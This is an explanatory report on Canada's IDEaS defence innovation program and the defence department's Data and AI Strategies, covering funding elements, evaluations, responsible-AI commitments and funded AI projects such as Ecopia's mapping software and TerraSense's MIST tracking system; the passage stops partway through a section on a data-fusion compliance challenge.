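# Canada's IDEaS program and the defence department's Artificial Intelligence Strategy

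## What IDEaS is and how it pays for outside innovation

Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security, or IDEaS, is a program of Canada's Department of National Defence (DND) that pays people outside the department to work on problems facing the Canadian Armed Forces (CAF). The department publishes a problem, which it calls a challenge. Companies, universities, non-profits and individuals send in proposals, and successful applicants get development funding, a prize, a place to show a prototype, or a trial with military users. Some of the work serves police, fire and paramedic services too. Artificial intelligence was one of the subjects of the first call for proposals in April 2018, six years before DND and the CAF published their joint Artificial Intelligence Strategy.

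The case for such a program is that significant new technology now comes from universities and commercial firms, and militaries then adapt it, as the Department of National Defence's *A New Approach to Defence Innovation* describes. Previously, government laboratories did most of Canada's defence innovation, with only modest help from industry and academics, according to *Successfully generating defence and security IDEaS from coast to coast*, an article in the defence magazine Vanguard. Allies had already begun funding outside innovators. The department's *Why was IDEaS created?* cites the American Third Offset Strategy of 2014, at US$3.6 billion a year, and two Australian programs and a British one from 2016.

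### Origin, budget and organization

The Canadian government announced IDEaS in June 2017 as initiative 105 of its defence policy, *Strong, Secure, Engaged*. Harjit Sajjan, then the defence minister, launched the program on April 9, 2018. The Department of National Defence's *National Defence launches IDEaS Program to solve Defence and Security challenges* (2018) gives the promised funding as $1.6 billion over 20 years, an average of $80 million a year. The department's current description, *How IDEaS works*, gives the investment as "over $1 billion" for the same 20 years and does not explain the lower figure. Both can be true, but it is safer to treat $1.6 billion as the original commitment than as today's budget.

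The first call set out 16 challenges and gave applicants six weeks to respond. It drew more than 600 proposals, and within nine months the Department of National Defence (DND) had signed 160 contracts worth $26.8 million, according to its *Defence invests in Canada's Innovation Community for Defence and Security Solutions* (2019). This was more than the staff could comfortably handle. DND's internal *Evaluation of the IDEaS Program* (2023) found that the program then cut the number of contracts to match what it and the rest of the department could manage.

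IDEaS belongs to Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC), DND's science organization, which is led by an assistant deputy minister. The navy, army, air force, special forces and outside bodies such as the Royal Canadian Mounted Police can all submit problems. DRDC collects these problems and decides which ones go to IDEaS.

Of the 23 program analysts who answered the evaluators' survey, 74 per cent disagreed that IDEaS had the strategic direction it needed to rank the problems it received. Many wrote that the CAF were far removed from the ranking. The survey was small, but managers made the same complaint in interviews. The department promised a new method of collecting and sorting challenges by December 2024.

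Parliament gives the program money for contracts, under which the Department of National Defence (DND) buys research, a demonstration or the use of a product, and for grants and contributions, which support a recipient's own work. Up to March 2022, IDEaS spent its contract money roughly as planned but used only $31.7 million, or 42 per cent, of the $75 million available for grants and contributions. Staff told DND evaluators that there had been too few suitable challenges. The pandemic added to the underspending by emptying the university laboratories that receive most of the grant and contribution money.

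### The five funding elements

IDEaS supports innovators in five ways, which it calls elements, each suited to a different stage of a technology's development. The program places proposals using technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale of maturity from 1 to 9. At levels 1 to 3, the innovator has an idea but still has to show that it is feasible. Levels 4 and 5 are for design. From level 6 onward, the innovator builds and tests a prototype, with testing in real-world conditions starting at level 7.

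**Competitive Projects** can support a technology along the whole scale. The Department of National Defence's *Competitive Projects* divides the money into three steps:

- up to $250,000 over six months, for solutions at TRL 1 to 3
- up to $1.5 million over a year, for TRL 4 and 5
- up to $5 million, for TRL 6 to 9

Together these add up to the program's advertised $6.75 million. An innovator can enter at whichever step matches the solution's maturity, so only one who starts at the first step and passes every assessment could collect the full amount. In return, DND gets progress reports and sometimes a demonstration, and it can stop paying at the end of each step.

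The old ceiling was $1.2 million, with $200,000 for the first six months and $1 million for the following year. The Department of National Defence (DND) raised it in 2024–25, a change that its *2024-2025 IDEaS Annual Report* ranks among the program's most significant to date. The third step, which funds the most mature work, accounts for $5 million of the increase, and the first two steps grew by a combined $550,000. Under the old limits, an innovator could finish a design and then find no development money in this element for the expensive work of building and testing it.

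**Innovation Networks** fund research by teams called micro-nets. A Canadian university must lead each team, which needs members from at least three institutions. The Department of National Defence (DND)'s *Innovation Networks* offers a non-repayable contribution of up to $3 million over 48 months for work at TRL 1 to 6. In 2023 the limit was $1.5 million over three years. DND gets mainly knowledge, along with a group of researchers who have learned to work on defence problems. One recent call, DND's *Cognition and trust*, concerns teams of people and autonomous machines.

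**Contests** cover the same range of maturity, TRL 1 to 6, but pay in prizes. According to the Department of National Defence (DND)'s *Contests*, a contest can make a single award or run over several rounds, with fewer competitors in each. DND can therefore compare several approaches to a problem before choosing one. A contest on forecasting global threats gave ten innovators $25,000 each to develop their concepts, while one on modernizing NORAD, the joint Canadian-American command that watches for attacks on the continent, gave nineteen semi-finalists $1 million each.

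**Sandboxes** are test events for prototypes at TRL 5 or higher. The military supplies the site, targets, data collection and experts, and innovators bring and operate their own technology. An event typically hosts eight to twelve innovators over three to five weeks, each for two to five days. According to the Department of National Defence (DND) page *Sandboxes*, IDEaS charges nothing for the site and refunds part of the travel and shipping costs, but it does not pay for development. Some events award prizes. At a 2024 event in Alberta, 15 innovators from five countries demonstrated ways of countering drones, and three of them shared $1.75 million. Each participant receives a written report of what the military observed. DND learns what is coming onto the market, which may influence later purchases.

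**Test Drives** are for products that are almost finished. DND buys, leases, rents or borrows a small quantity, which military staff try out under DND's own test plan. According to the Department of National Defence's *Test Drives*, a product must already have completed TRL 6. Most suppliers come in through an open call, but a firm that has finished another IDEaS element may be invited straight to a trial. The supplier is paid for the product and any training or repairs in the contract, and receives feedback where security rules allow. By autumn 2022, the program had spent $22.74 million on Test Drives.

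An innovator can move from one of these elements to the next, but the final stage is a trial. Neither a Sandbox nor a Test Drive commits DND to buying anything, however well the technology performs. Any purchase has to go through the department's ordinary procurement, outside IDEaS.

### Applicants, selection and intellectual property

Competitive Projects are open to individuals, universities, non-profits, companies of any size and provincial, territorial or municipal governments. Federal and provincial Crown corporations (state-owned companies) cannot get this funding. Only Canadian innovators can enter Contests. Foreign companies may apply to Sandboxes and Test Drives, although Sandbox selectors consider Canadian content. IDEaS is therefore for Canadian industry when it pays for development, and more open when the military wants to see what already exists.

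Each call sets its own criteria, and applicants have to answer a published challenge, since neither Sandboxes nor Test Drives accept unsolicited proposals. The Department of National Defence's *Counter uncrewed aerial systems (urban) sandbox 2027* (2026), for example, describes a test of drone detection in downtown Ottawa in July 2027. The organizers prefer methods that differ substantively from existing radar, acoustic, radio and optical detection, and they may give priority to cheap sensor networks and to systems that work beyond visual line of sight. They also apply a federal research-security policy on applicants' affiliations.

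The 2023 evaluators interviewed six innovators. Many thought applying was easy, but about half were unsure when a decision would come. Half wanted more feedback, including a clear reason when the program did not choose them for a further phase.

The general terms for the five elements contain no conditions specific to AI. Such conditions can only come from individual calls, and some calls include them. For example, the Department of National Defence's *Reliable AI sensor fusion for real world missions* requires software that enforces legal and classification rules while it combines data. Applying the Artificial Intelligence Strategy's responsible-AI commitments therefore depends largely on whoever drafts each challenge.

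The published rules on intellectual property are clearest for Sandboxes. The Department of National Defence (2025) treats ownership of the solution's intellectual property as an eligibility question in its guide to the 2026 counter-drone event, and helloDarwin's *IDEaS*, a commercial guide to the funding, lists the condition as "Applicant owns IP". Organizers also keep the demonstrations separate so that competitors cannot watch one another. The general terms for the other four elements do not specify who owns what the funding helps create. In a Test Drive, DND acquires a limited quantity of a product, which suggests that the supplier keeps the underlying design, but a firm would need to check its own contract.

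### What the program funds in a year

In the year to March 31, 2025, IDEaS launched 6 challenges, signed 83 funding agreements and invested $63,324,174, or about $763,000 per agreement, according to the latest annual report. The total is below the $80 million a year that the original promise implied. Innovators in Ontario received $29.13 million, or 46 per cent of the total, and those in British Columbia received $12.78 million. Manitoba and New Brunswick received $20,000 each.

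Competitive Projects received 175 proposals that year and signed 10 projects, worth $11.18 million. These figures do not give a success rate, because selection and contracting take time. Some of the 10 projects may have come from earlier calls, and some of the 175 proposals may still have been waiting for a decision. Although Competitive Projects has a $6.75 million ceiling, its new projects averaged about $1.1 million, slightly below the old limit, and it received less than a fifth of the program's money.

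One of the report's statistics probably carries the wrong label. The online version describes its breakdown by type of innovator as a "distribution of funding", with 67.47 per cent going to small and medium-sized firms. Yet the percentages correspond exactly to a count of the 83 agreements:

| Type of innovator | Published share | Agreements, out of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized firms | 67.47% | 56 |
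| Academia | 15.66% | 13 |
| Large industry | 12.05% | 10 |
| Provincial and territorial governments | 3.61% | 3 |
| Non-profit organizations | 1.20% | 1 |

If the five percentages were shares of money, they would be unlikely to all match whole numbers out of 83. The PDF version, the Department of National Defence's *Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS) Annual Report 2024-2025* (2026), labels the same figures simply "Innovator types". So small firms signed about two-thirds of the agreements. Their share of the dollars is unknown and could be quite different, since awards range from $25,000 to $1 million or more.

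The report also does not make clear how much of the year's work involved AI. Jaspinder Komal, the head of DRDC, wrote in it that the program's work had "centered on applying artificial intelligence (AI) across defence challenges". The three Competitive Projects challenges it describes concern switching between mobile networks, linking ground and satellite communications, and identifying biological agents, and none of the descriptions specifies AI. Komal's remark better fits other parts of the program, such as the forecasting contest and a set of research networks for first responders. The report gives no total for AI spending.

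By August 2022, IDEaS had put $314.2 million into 624 projects with 284 recipients, an average of roughly half a million dollars per project. Some newer commitments are far larger. The Department of National Defence's *Launch the North*, a contest to develop Canadian space-launch technology, has $105 million over three years, which is more than IDEaS invested in all of 2024–25. A single project can receive up to $100 million.

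The program has also begun to deliver funding calls led by other parts of the department. BOREALIS, a federal bureau for defence research, is offering about $50 million for secure centres where government, industry and universities can work on quantum technology and uncrewed systems. The money goes through IDEaS, according to the Department of National Defence's *From innovation to operational advantage*.

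## What the Data Strategy and the AI Strategy ask of outside innovators

Each IDEaS challenge describes a problem the military wants solved. Applicants have to read the Data Strategy of September 2019 and the Artificial Intelligence Strategy of March 2024 to learn how DND and the CAF plan to manage the data that AI depends on and what limits they intend to put on AI. The department wants staff to carry out the two strategies together because a machine-learning system trained on poor data gives unreliable results.

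### The Data Strategy

The Data Strategy followed from the 2017 defence policy, which included several initiatives that depended on good data. According to the Department of National Defence's *Introduction*, the strategy covers data of every kind, from radar images and troop movements to X-rays and personnel records. In the *Foreword*, Jody Thomas, then the deputy minister, and General J.H. Vance, then the chief of the defence staff, warned that an organization that neglected its data risked facing better-informed and more agile adversaries (Thomas and Vance, 2019).

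The Department of National Defence's *Data strategy* sets out a plan with four areas. Data management means making named people responsible for each body of data, checking its quality against a common standard and keeping an inventory. Under tools and environment, the department promised software that any staff member could use and places to experiment. Literacy means teaching staff to judge the quality of data. Under culture, the department wants people to use data routinely in decisions and to present the results even when they contradict known preferences.

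The strategy also has an ethical principle that staff should manage data throughout its life to eliminate bias, keep it fit for use and follow the Code of Ethics. The Department of National Defence's *Annex C — Data-driven advanced technologies* sets a lower and probably more realistic standard for bias, stating that AI needs large datasets that are "largely removed of bias".

IDEaS was 17 months old when the strategy came out, yet it does not appear in the foreword, the introduction, the case for change, the four areas, the roadmap or the annexes on organization and technology. The "sandboxes" that the department promised in the strategy are computing environments for its own personnel and have no connection to the IDEaS test events of the same name.

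### Why military data matters to an outside AI firm

A company that wants to predict engine failures on a warship needs years of sensor readings, along with repair logs that show which readings came before a breakdown. It also needs someone to explain what the data fields mean and someone with the authority to release the data. The security classification must be right, because the company's engineers may never see the records if it is too high and may put sensitive information on a commercial cloud if it is too low.

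In 2019 the department was far from able to supply all this. Branches held data in silos and staff were reluctant to share it even with colleagues, according to the Department of National Defence's *Case for change*. The department had no agreed framework for deciding who could use which data. Its structure was part of the reason. Its *Annex B — Organization context* describes the top-level branches as semi-autonomous, often with their own IT systems and ways of working. An outside firm was unlikely to get easier access than the department's own analysts.

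To address what it called "rigid security practices", the Department of National Defence proposed granting access according to the sensitivity of the data and the user's role. This reform would probably help outside firms the most. The department's *High-level roadmap* gave it the highest of three effort ratings and did not include it among the four top priorities, which were governance, data quality, data policies and a definition of data literacy. All the timelines depended on funding.

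Four years later, the department's internal evaluators found that progress had been slow. The Department of National Defence's *Evaluation of Using Data as a Strategic Asset* (2023) examined 14 recent decision-support systems from nine branches. Nine of the systems worked and five were still in development. The branches had almost no contact with one another, and had built what the evaluators called a patchwork. Data were still not accessible enough or updated often enough, and one interviewee complained about having to go through the chain of command to get them.

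But the evaluators also found that bad data had not stopped any of the 14 teams. All of them ran into data problems while building their systems and used the work to address them. The evaluators therefore advised caution about spending on "abstract data literacy activities" or on general exercises to improve data. This is an objection to the Data Strategy, because it implies that the department should build useful things and repair the data along the way.

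This objection is weaker for outside firms. The internal teams succeeded largely because they already understood their data and had access to the core of it, and an IDEaS contractor usually starts with neither. The branches also chose which systems to show the evaluators, and most of these were dashboards, portals and reports, which place much lower demands on data than machine learning does. A contractor is most likely to succeed with a military partner who owns the relevant data and wants the product.

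### The AI Strategy's aim and lines of effort

The AI Strategy (Department of National Defence, 2024) commits DND and the CAF to becoming "AI-enabled" by 2030. The department wants AI that gives an advantage in battle, works with allies' systems and makes administration more efficient. The strategy sets no numerical target, and the department planned to assess its current use of AI before choosing indicators to measure progress.

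It was frank about the starting point. AI work was "fragmented", with each command proceeding independently, and no roadmap existed for coordinating investments. Some units had real expertise while others had little. Specialists in uniform described their AI skills as career-limiting, and some left as a result. The department divided its response into five lines of effort:

| Line of effort | Main commitments | Likely effect on outside innovators |
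|---|---|---|
| Fielding and employing AI | An AI Centre, a maturity assessment, tools for evaluating and buying AI | Common processes for bringing in technology |
| Change management | Decisions at the lowest suitable level, tolerance of early failure, budgets that include AI's data and staff costs | More units free to try a product |
| Ethics, safety and trust | Ethics principles, a risk framework, technical and ethical standards | Requirements that last for the product's whole life |
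| Talent and training | A review of workforce needs, new training, new routes for recruiting specialists | Better-informed buyers and some staff exchanges |
| Partnerships | Work with allies, universities and firms, simpler procurement, security guidelines | Funding and shared data, with more scrutiny of partners |

The department gives firms deciding what to build little guidance on which uses of AI the military cares about most. It states a general preference for projects that support operations, readiness and the rebuilding of the forces' strength. It refers readers to Annex A for a fuller list of potential focus areas, but the published PDF has no Annex A.

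Both of the strategy's worked examples came from inside the department, and neither was IDEaS-funded work. In one, DRDC analysts used three years of data from four systems aboard navy ships to train neural networks to spot the anomalies that precede a failure. Early results showed the software could predict the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75 per cent of the time, though it also raised false alarms. The other is a chatbot that answers questions about military dress policy. Its developers put its accuracy at over 90 per cent, but it had run only in test environments.

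### Where IDEaS fits in

The department acknowledges in the AI Strategy that the most advanced AI is now usually found in industry, universities and the open-source community. The strategy mentions IDEaS, the program that pays these groups, only four times, always as one item among several.

The most substantial mention of IDEaS is in the description of the AI Centre. The Centre would work with IDEaS, DRDC's laboratories, the military's warfare centres and other branches to coordinate priorities for AI and help successful projects grow. This coordination could have addressed a complaint from IDEaS's own analysts, who told evaluators that they lacked direction when ranking problems. However, the same passage gives the Centre, rather than IDEaS, the job of finding promising outside technology and promoting its use.

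The next mention of IDEaS is about partnerships with companies and universities. These should include "traditional funding models and existing initiatives", such as IDEaS and a sister program, Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security, but also more grand challenges, hackathons and design sessions with start-ups. The contrast is a little odd because an IDEaS Contest, with its prizes and knockout rounds, is already close to a grand challenge.

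IDEaS then appears in connection with the Mobility initiative, a personnel exchange between IDEaS partners that the department cites as a way to build skills. Finally, IDEaS is on a list of existing ways to expand successful solutions across the organization. Support for such solutions "could include" IDEaS but, in stronger wording, "should also extend to" new funding lines for priority military capabilities and new ways of putting challenges to industry.

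The Department of National Defence therefore treated IDEaS as a useful existing tool, but not a sufficient one. It gave the program no AI budget, no target for AI projects and no instruction to favour AI over other technologies. No other body got a budget either. The strategy contains no dollar figures, only a commitment to work out what AI's data, infrastructure and staff will cost and to build those costs into future projects. By comparison, *Militarizing AI*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, puts American military spending on AI at close to US$2 billion a year.

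Most of what the department asks of outside partners in return concerns security. It sees them as a possible weak point because academics work in global networks that are hard to secure and Canadian companies are targets for industrial espionage. It promised guidelines for protecting these partnerships, and wants attention to supply chains and to export controls on sensitive technology. It also acknowledged obstacles on its own side, including protecting partners' intellectual property.

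### The responsible-AI commitments

The Department of National Defence's best-known commitment is to keep human involvement in proportion to a system's risk and impact. Low-risk uses may need minimal involvement, but applications involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decision before the system carries it out. The department does not specify what that person has to check or how much time they should have.

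That omission matters because a person can be present without exercising much judgment. In *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, da Mota argues that AI in the decision loop may weaken the judgment it is supposed to support, through bias, loss of skill and blurred accountability. A supplier could satisfy the letter of the rule with an approval button. Whether the operator has enough information to refuse depends on the system's design, so the contract has to require that information.

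In its guiding principles, the department wants decisions and outcomes to be explainable and transparent "where possible". A later passage requires staff to justify and document any use of AI to support human judgment, with mechanisms to make the final decisions traceable and explainable. This requirement is not limited to cases where it is possible. For a firm whose product relies on a large neural network, the difference could decide whether the product is acceptable.

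Projects must also apply Gender-Based Analysis Plus, the federal government's method for assessing how a policy or program affects different groups of people. In AI, the main concern is harm from biased data or algorithms. Projects must continue this analysis, and keep meeting the ethical, equity and security requirements, from the system's design and purchase to its retirement.

The department promised a set of ethics principles, operating practices and a risk framework, with the AI Centre leading the work. The framework would cover risks to people's rights, health and economic interests, and to ecosystems, and would match the degree of transparency and human involvement to the risk. The department observed that many organizations publish AI principles without explaining how to follow them, and it wanted to give project teams clear steps.

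The wording is softer for outside suppliers. The department says it will "encourage" vendors to adopt AI principles and put them into practice, but not that it will require them to. The line of effort on ethics does not mention IDEaS.

Some rules already existed when the strategy came out, including Canadian and international law, rules of engagement, the military's targeting procedures, security policies and the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which governs software that makes or supports administrative decisions. The government's code for advanced generative AI is voluntary. The department also warned that some defence uses may fall outside the policies of the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for federal departments, and that the department's own branches would then have to write guidance. The promised framework therefore matters most for those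 uses.

### What the department had delivered by 2026

The AI Centre opened in the summer of 2024, a few months after the AI Strategy. According to the Department of National Defence's *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future* (2026), it belongs to the Digital Services Group and is responsible for carrying out the strategy. It runs an annual conference and an AI Project Inventory intended to reduce duplication and help teams reuse each other's work. It also offers training, playbooks, case studies and advice on obstacles to adoption.

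It is less clear whether the department has kept its other promises. An office created in December 2022 to run the department's digital transformation was supposed to follow the strategy with a staged implementation plan, including timelines, milestones and performance indicators. The June 2026 account of the Centre mentions "implementation guidance" but no such plan. According to the account, the Centre already provides "responsible AI frameworks" and is still developing and sharing governance frameworks. The account does not identify a finished set of ethics principles or the life-cycle risk framework. These may exist as internal documents. The department appears to have created the institution and some of the guidance, but an outsider cannot tell from this account how much of the rest is complete.

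That uncertainty is a problem for IDEaS applicants. The department directs its own personnel to the Centre's SharePoint site for guidance on responsible AI. Unless the published challenges include the same requirements, a start-up has no obvious way to know what its system will eventually have to meet. The account also does not mention IDEaS or indicate whether the inventory includes projects that IDEaS has funded.

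### Criticism and the department's position

The sharpest criticism comes from a witness the department had consulted on the strategy. In testimony to the House of Commons defence committee, published by openparliament.ca, the witness called for more substance and for clarity about which systems the military may use, and for what. Recruiting software and targeting software raise very different concerns, and the witness said no clear policy yet set out which systems were allowed. The witness also doubted that technical fixes would be enough to deal with bias, and wanted the department to settle who makes decisions and who is accountable for them.

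Salt (2025), in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Defence*, is milder. The paper draws on an Ottawa conference that Triple Helix, a Canadian defence forum, organized for military, industry and other participants. Salt calls the AI Centre "an excellent first step" but only the start of implementation, and wants debate to lead to "tangible outputs". Salt thinks clear guidelines would spare commanders from working out for themselves whether a particular use of AI is acceptable. Salt also reports that security classification can keep staff from using sensitive data with more open AI tools such as Copilot, six years after the Data Strategy promised a more flexible approach.

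The department has not answered these critics point by point. Bill Blair, then the defence minister, gave its general position at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, where Canada was among 61 countries that endorsed the summit's document on responsible use. According to a Canadian Press report carried by CKOM, Blair said that AI would improve the work of military personnel without replacing them, and that humans would "always remain at the forefront of significant decisions". That phrase is vaguer than the strategy's own rule on lethal force, and a commander or supplier could not tell from it which systems are allowed.

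The AI Centre's playbooks and inventory meet Salt's request for practical results better than they meet the committee witness's request. The witness's request is harder to meet with general guidance because it requires something like a list, or at least a rule for each class of use. The department's 2026 account of the Centre describes neither.

### The exclusion of general AI

The AI Strategy also covers only "narrow" AI, meaning tools for specific tasks such as recognizing patterns or detecting anomalies, and this limit has become more awkward with time. The Department of National Defence wrote in 2024 that even the most advanced AI was narrow. It excluded general AI, which it defined as able to perform any cognitive task at least as well as a human, because experts disagreed about when or whether anyone would develop it. The strategy's comparison of human and artificial intelligence lists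 "cannot learn across problems" among AI's weaknesses.

This was already a poor description of large language models, which the strategy covers under generative AI, and by 2026 it was badly out of date. In June of that year, the British government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) said that AI models had surpassed "PhD-level intelligence" and that their capabilities were doubling every four months. Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security, writing in the same forum as da Mota, reports that Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a scenario exercise on advanced AI. Its conclusion was that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years, which would be around the AI Strategy's deadline of 2030.

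Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 does not fill the gap. Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, pointed out that the strategy contains little about defence or weapons. The group welcomed the government's focus on civilian benefits but would have liked some guardrails.

The old definition also makes the promised risk framework harder to apply. Matching human involvement to risk is fairly straightforward when a product does one thing, such as predicting engine failures, but a general-purpose model can both summarize maintenance logs and help select targets. An assessment made when the military first tests or buys such a model would cover only the uses considered at the time, so the department would need to approve each use separately and check again when the supplier updates the model.

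## AI projects that IDEaS has funded and tested

The two AI products that have gone furthest through IDEaS are narrow AI, as the AI Strategy defines it. One extracts map features from overhead imagery, and the other picks out objects in video. Their makers answered the program's first call for proposals in 2018, and the military finished testing both products six years later, in 2024.

### Ecopia's mapping software

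Ecopia Tech Corporation of Toronto entered IDEaS through the Department of National Defence's *Detection and Classification of Objects of Interest* challenge. The challenge sought technology that could identify and track people or objects, even camouflaged ones, and help soldiers tell combatants from non-combatants. Ecopia's software has a narrower use. It finds and classifies terrain features and objects in geospatial images, so analysts have less to trace by hand.

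Canadian Forces Intelligence Command tested the software in a $5.8 million Test Drive that ended in May 2024. The aim was to shorten the time between ordering an image and distributing the intelligence drawn from it. In its 2024–25 annual report, the Department of National Defence concluded that automated feature extraction "can significantly accelerate geospatial analysis", with less work for analysts. The department did not publish how much time the software saved, or how often it missed a building or marked one that was not there.

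Ecopia has since received more public money, most of it for further development. The federal grants register lists a $4 million IDEaS contribution from July 2024 to June 2026 under the Department of National Defence's *Ecopia AI GEOINT*. The contribution's stated purpose repeats the 2018 challenge almost word for word. The entry is filed under Innovation Networks, which is odd because a university normally has to lead those networks and Ecopia is a company. In February 2026, the federal industry department signed a $2.42 million research contract with Ecopia, listed on CanadaBuys, the government's procurement site, as *Ecopia AI Sensor-Agnostic Intelligence Platform*.

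The closest thing to adoption is CanadaBuys' *Ecopia Imagery Software Advanced Contract Award Notice*. The CAF's Mapping and Charting Establishment, which makes maps and supplies geospatial data to the whole department, needs a single off-the-shelf AI mapping product. In this type of notice, the government announces that it intends to buy from a particular supplier unless another firm shows it can meet the requirement. The notice closed on March 2, 2026, but it does not prove that a contract followed.

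Britain's Ministry of Defence has also arranged a trial in which Ecopia processes imagery supplied to it and the ministry assesses the result, according to the award notice *Automated Feature Extraction (AFE) Trial data (Ecopia)* (2025).

### TerraSense's MIST

TerraSense Analytics of Kelowna, British Columbia, was building software to identify tree species from the air when DND asked whether it could also identify an armoured vehicle, according to Vancouver Tech Journal's *TerraSense built AI for forestry*.

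The CAF had too few people to watch all the video from its newly acquired surveillance aircraft, and interpreting the feeds took up a great deal of staff time, according to the Department of National Defence's *What's in that Full Motion Video?*. The department wanted one operator to be able to follow several feeds at once. It suggested tools that would track vehicles and people, model normal life in an area and raise an alert about anything unusual, such as a car driving against the traffic.

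TerraSense's answer was MIST (Multimodal Input Surveillance and Tracking), a hardware and software system that detects and tracks objects across several kinds of sensor. It can work from crewed or uncrewed aircraft or from a ground station. The Department of National Defence's *Contract Details* lists the contract at $8,976,341, from May 2022 to May 2025. That is more than the firm's annual sales, which Canadian Defence Review's company profile *TerraSense Analytics* gives as $8.5 million, so a single trial can matter a great deal to a firm of 43 people.

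The Canadian Army and DRDC tried MIST at Fort Irwin, California, during Project Convergence Capstone 4, a multinational experiment. The Test Drive ended in August 2024. The Department of National Defence's published lesson was that combining data from several sensors improves detection and tracking in cluttered environments. Engineers would have expected this general finding about sensor fusion before the trial, and it does not show how reliably MIST found vehicles or how often it distracted operators with false alerts.

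More testing seems to have followed. TerraSense won a $2.22 million contract, listed on CanadaBuys as *Call for Proposals TS7*, under the testing stream of Innovative Solutions Canada, a separate federal program. The contract ran for 13 months from October 2024, and CanadaBuys lists its delivery locations as including Edmonton, Petawawa and Oromocto, which all have major army bases.

A TerraSense vice-president told Canadian Defence Review that the company was working with the army to begin bringing MIST into "early adopter service". The magazine's profile also lists a current DND project on integration for the deployment in Latvia, where Canada leads a NATO brigade. This is the best sign that either product is reaching soldiers on operations, but it comes from the supplier, and integration work can end without a product entering regular use.

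### The ship-failure model as a comparison

DND's own analysts built the ship-failure model in the AI Strategy, and the department has published better numbers for it. DND says the navy asked for the work in 2018. Navy ships record the state of their machinery every half second. The analysts grouped readings from the propulsion engine, the generator, the gearbox, and the shaft and propellers into five-minute blocks. They labelled the data as normal or as preceding a failure, and checked the failures against repair logs and deficiency reports.

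They then trained autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress a set of readings and then reconstruct it. A network that has learned the patterns of a healthy engine reconstructs healthy readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large error is a warning sign.

In early results, the model predicted 75 per cent of repairs up to a week ahead, with some false alarms. This probably means it caught three failures in four. Suppose a ship had four failures in a year and the model predicted three. If it raised six alarms, half were correct, and the engineers would take the next one seriously. If it raised 60, 57 led to wasted inspections, and the crew would soon ignore it. Both cases fit the 75 per cent figure. "Up to a week" could also include warnings that came only an hour before the breakdown.

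The navy figure is incomplete, but outsiders can question it. The two Test Drives together cost nearly $15 million and produced no public figures. DND may have good reasons for this. Details of when MIST fails would help anyone trying to hide from it, and suppliers may regard test data as confidential. These reasons are less persuasive for Ecopia, since the share of buildings its software finds in a commercial image of a Canadian city would reveal little.

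IDEaS also funds outside work on the navy's problem of predicting equipment failures. COVE's *GSTS Awarded Contract from DND's IDEaS Program* announces a contract for a maritime AI company to develop software for this. The department could find out whether outside AI is better than what it can build by running that software and its in-house model on the same ships' data.

A newer Test Drive deals more directly with command decisions. DND awarded Larus Technologies $8.3 million for field trials of MAABI, a tactical planning and analysis tool for commanders and analysts, according to Vanguard's *DND backs AI decision advantage with $8.3M award to Larus Technologies*. MAABI's accuracy will be harder to measure because nobody can rerun an operation to see how a rejected plan would have turned out.

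### Forecasting conflict: the Fast Forward contest

Forecasts are easier to score, since they can be checked against what happens. The Department of National Defence already uses teams of analysts and public information to warn of crises abroad. In October 2024 its IDEaS program launched *Fast forward*, a contest for statistical or machine-learning models that predict how many people armed conflict will kill over a given period.

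All entrants use data from the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The data cover past deaths, conflict history, geography, population, the economy, institutions, protest and welfare. Because VIEWS is public, the contest avoids the access problems that delay other AI work by outsiders. But a model's success with public data may be a poor guide to how much it would help analysts who also have secret intelligence.

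The best three entrants will share $275,000, with $150,000 for first place, on top of the ten $25,000 development grants. The contest costs $525,000 in grants and prizes, about 6 per cent of the MIST contract. One of the grants, the Department of National Defence's *Explainable AI and Machine Learning-based Methodologies for Forecasting Emerging Global Threats*, runs until May 2027. The department expected to name the winners in fall 2026 but has not listed any.

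Each forecast must come with a machine-generated explanation, and the judges rank the two together. An explanation might be that recent deaths and a rise in protests raised the forecast for a province. This describes how the model behaves, not why people there are fighting, but an analyst could use it to notice that the model was relying on an outdated report. A fluent explanation could also persuade the judges, and later the analysts, to trust a weak forecast.

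PRIO ran its own prediction challenge with VIEWS and had researchers estimate the uncertainty of their forecasts, so that decision-makers would also hear about unlikely disasters. DND's contest page does not mention uncertainty. A military planner would want to know whether an average forecast of 20 deaths means that about 20 people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 1 per cent chance of 2,000 deaths and a 99 per cent chance of none.

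### Lighting the Path with AI

Some of the program's AI money is for police, firefighters and paramedics. Lighting the Path with AI funds six research networks at up to $2 million each over three years. The maximum total, $12 million, is not far below the cost of the two Test Drives. IDEaS supports the scheme, and DRDC's Centre for Security Science manages it through a public-safety program.

Emergency services collect more data than they can use during an incident, a problem similar to the one behind MIST. The networks work on analysis for senior decision-makers, tools for responders in the field, and ways to spot trends by combining information from several services. One network, led by the Vancouver company EarthDaily Analytics, is building a system to help firefighters make decisions about wildfires. The Department of National Defence's *AI based Wildfire Intelligence System providing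 Critical Decision Support to Fire Fighters* lists the network's funding as $1,998,550, from July 2024 to January 2028.

The Canadian Safety and Security Program's *Innovation Networks Applicant Guide* (2023) requires each network to have at least three organizations, including a provincial, territorial or municipal government that represents the eventual users. This is sensible, and the Test Drive firms would probably have benefited from a committed user that early. A company can lead the network, unlike in a standard IDEaS network. No single piece of equipment may cost more than $5,000, which rules out buying a powerful server for training AI models.

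Unlike the general IDEaS terms, the guide is also clear about intellectual property. Recipients own what they create. The government may require a permanent, royalty-free licence to use it for government purposes, but cannot sell it.

The Canadian Safety and Security Program expected to spend about $9 million in total. Since EarthDaily received almost the full $2 million, either the other five networks received about $1.4 million each on average or the program spent more than expected. The projects are still running, and the department's annual report describes their subjects but gives no results.

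### The Fusion Compliance Engine

A challenge that opened in June 2026 has the most explicit link to the AI Strategy, because DND lists the strategy among the plans that the work supports. DND wants software called a Fusion Compliance Engine to control what happens when a military system combines data from drones, radar, cameras and intercepted signals. The data have different security classifications, and one mistake in merging them can expose a source. People now prevent such mistakes with manual reviews and checklists, which are too slow for the volume of data.

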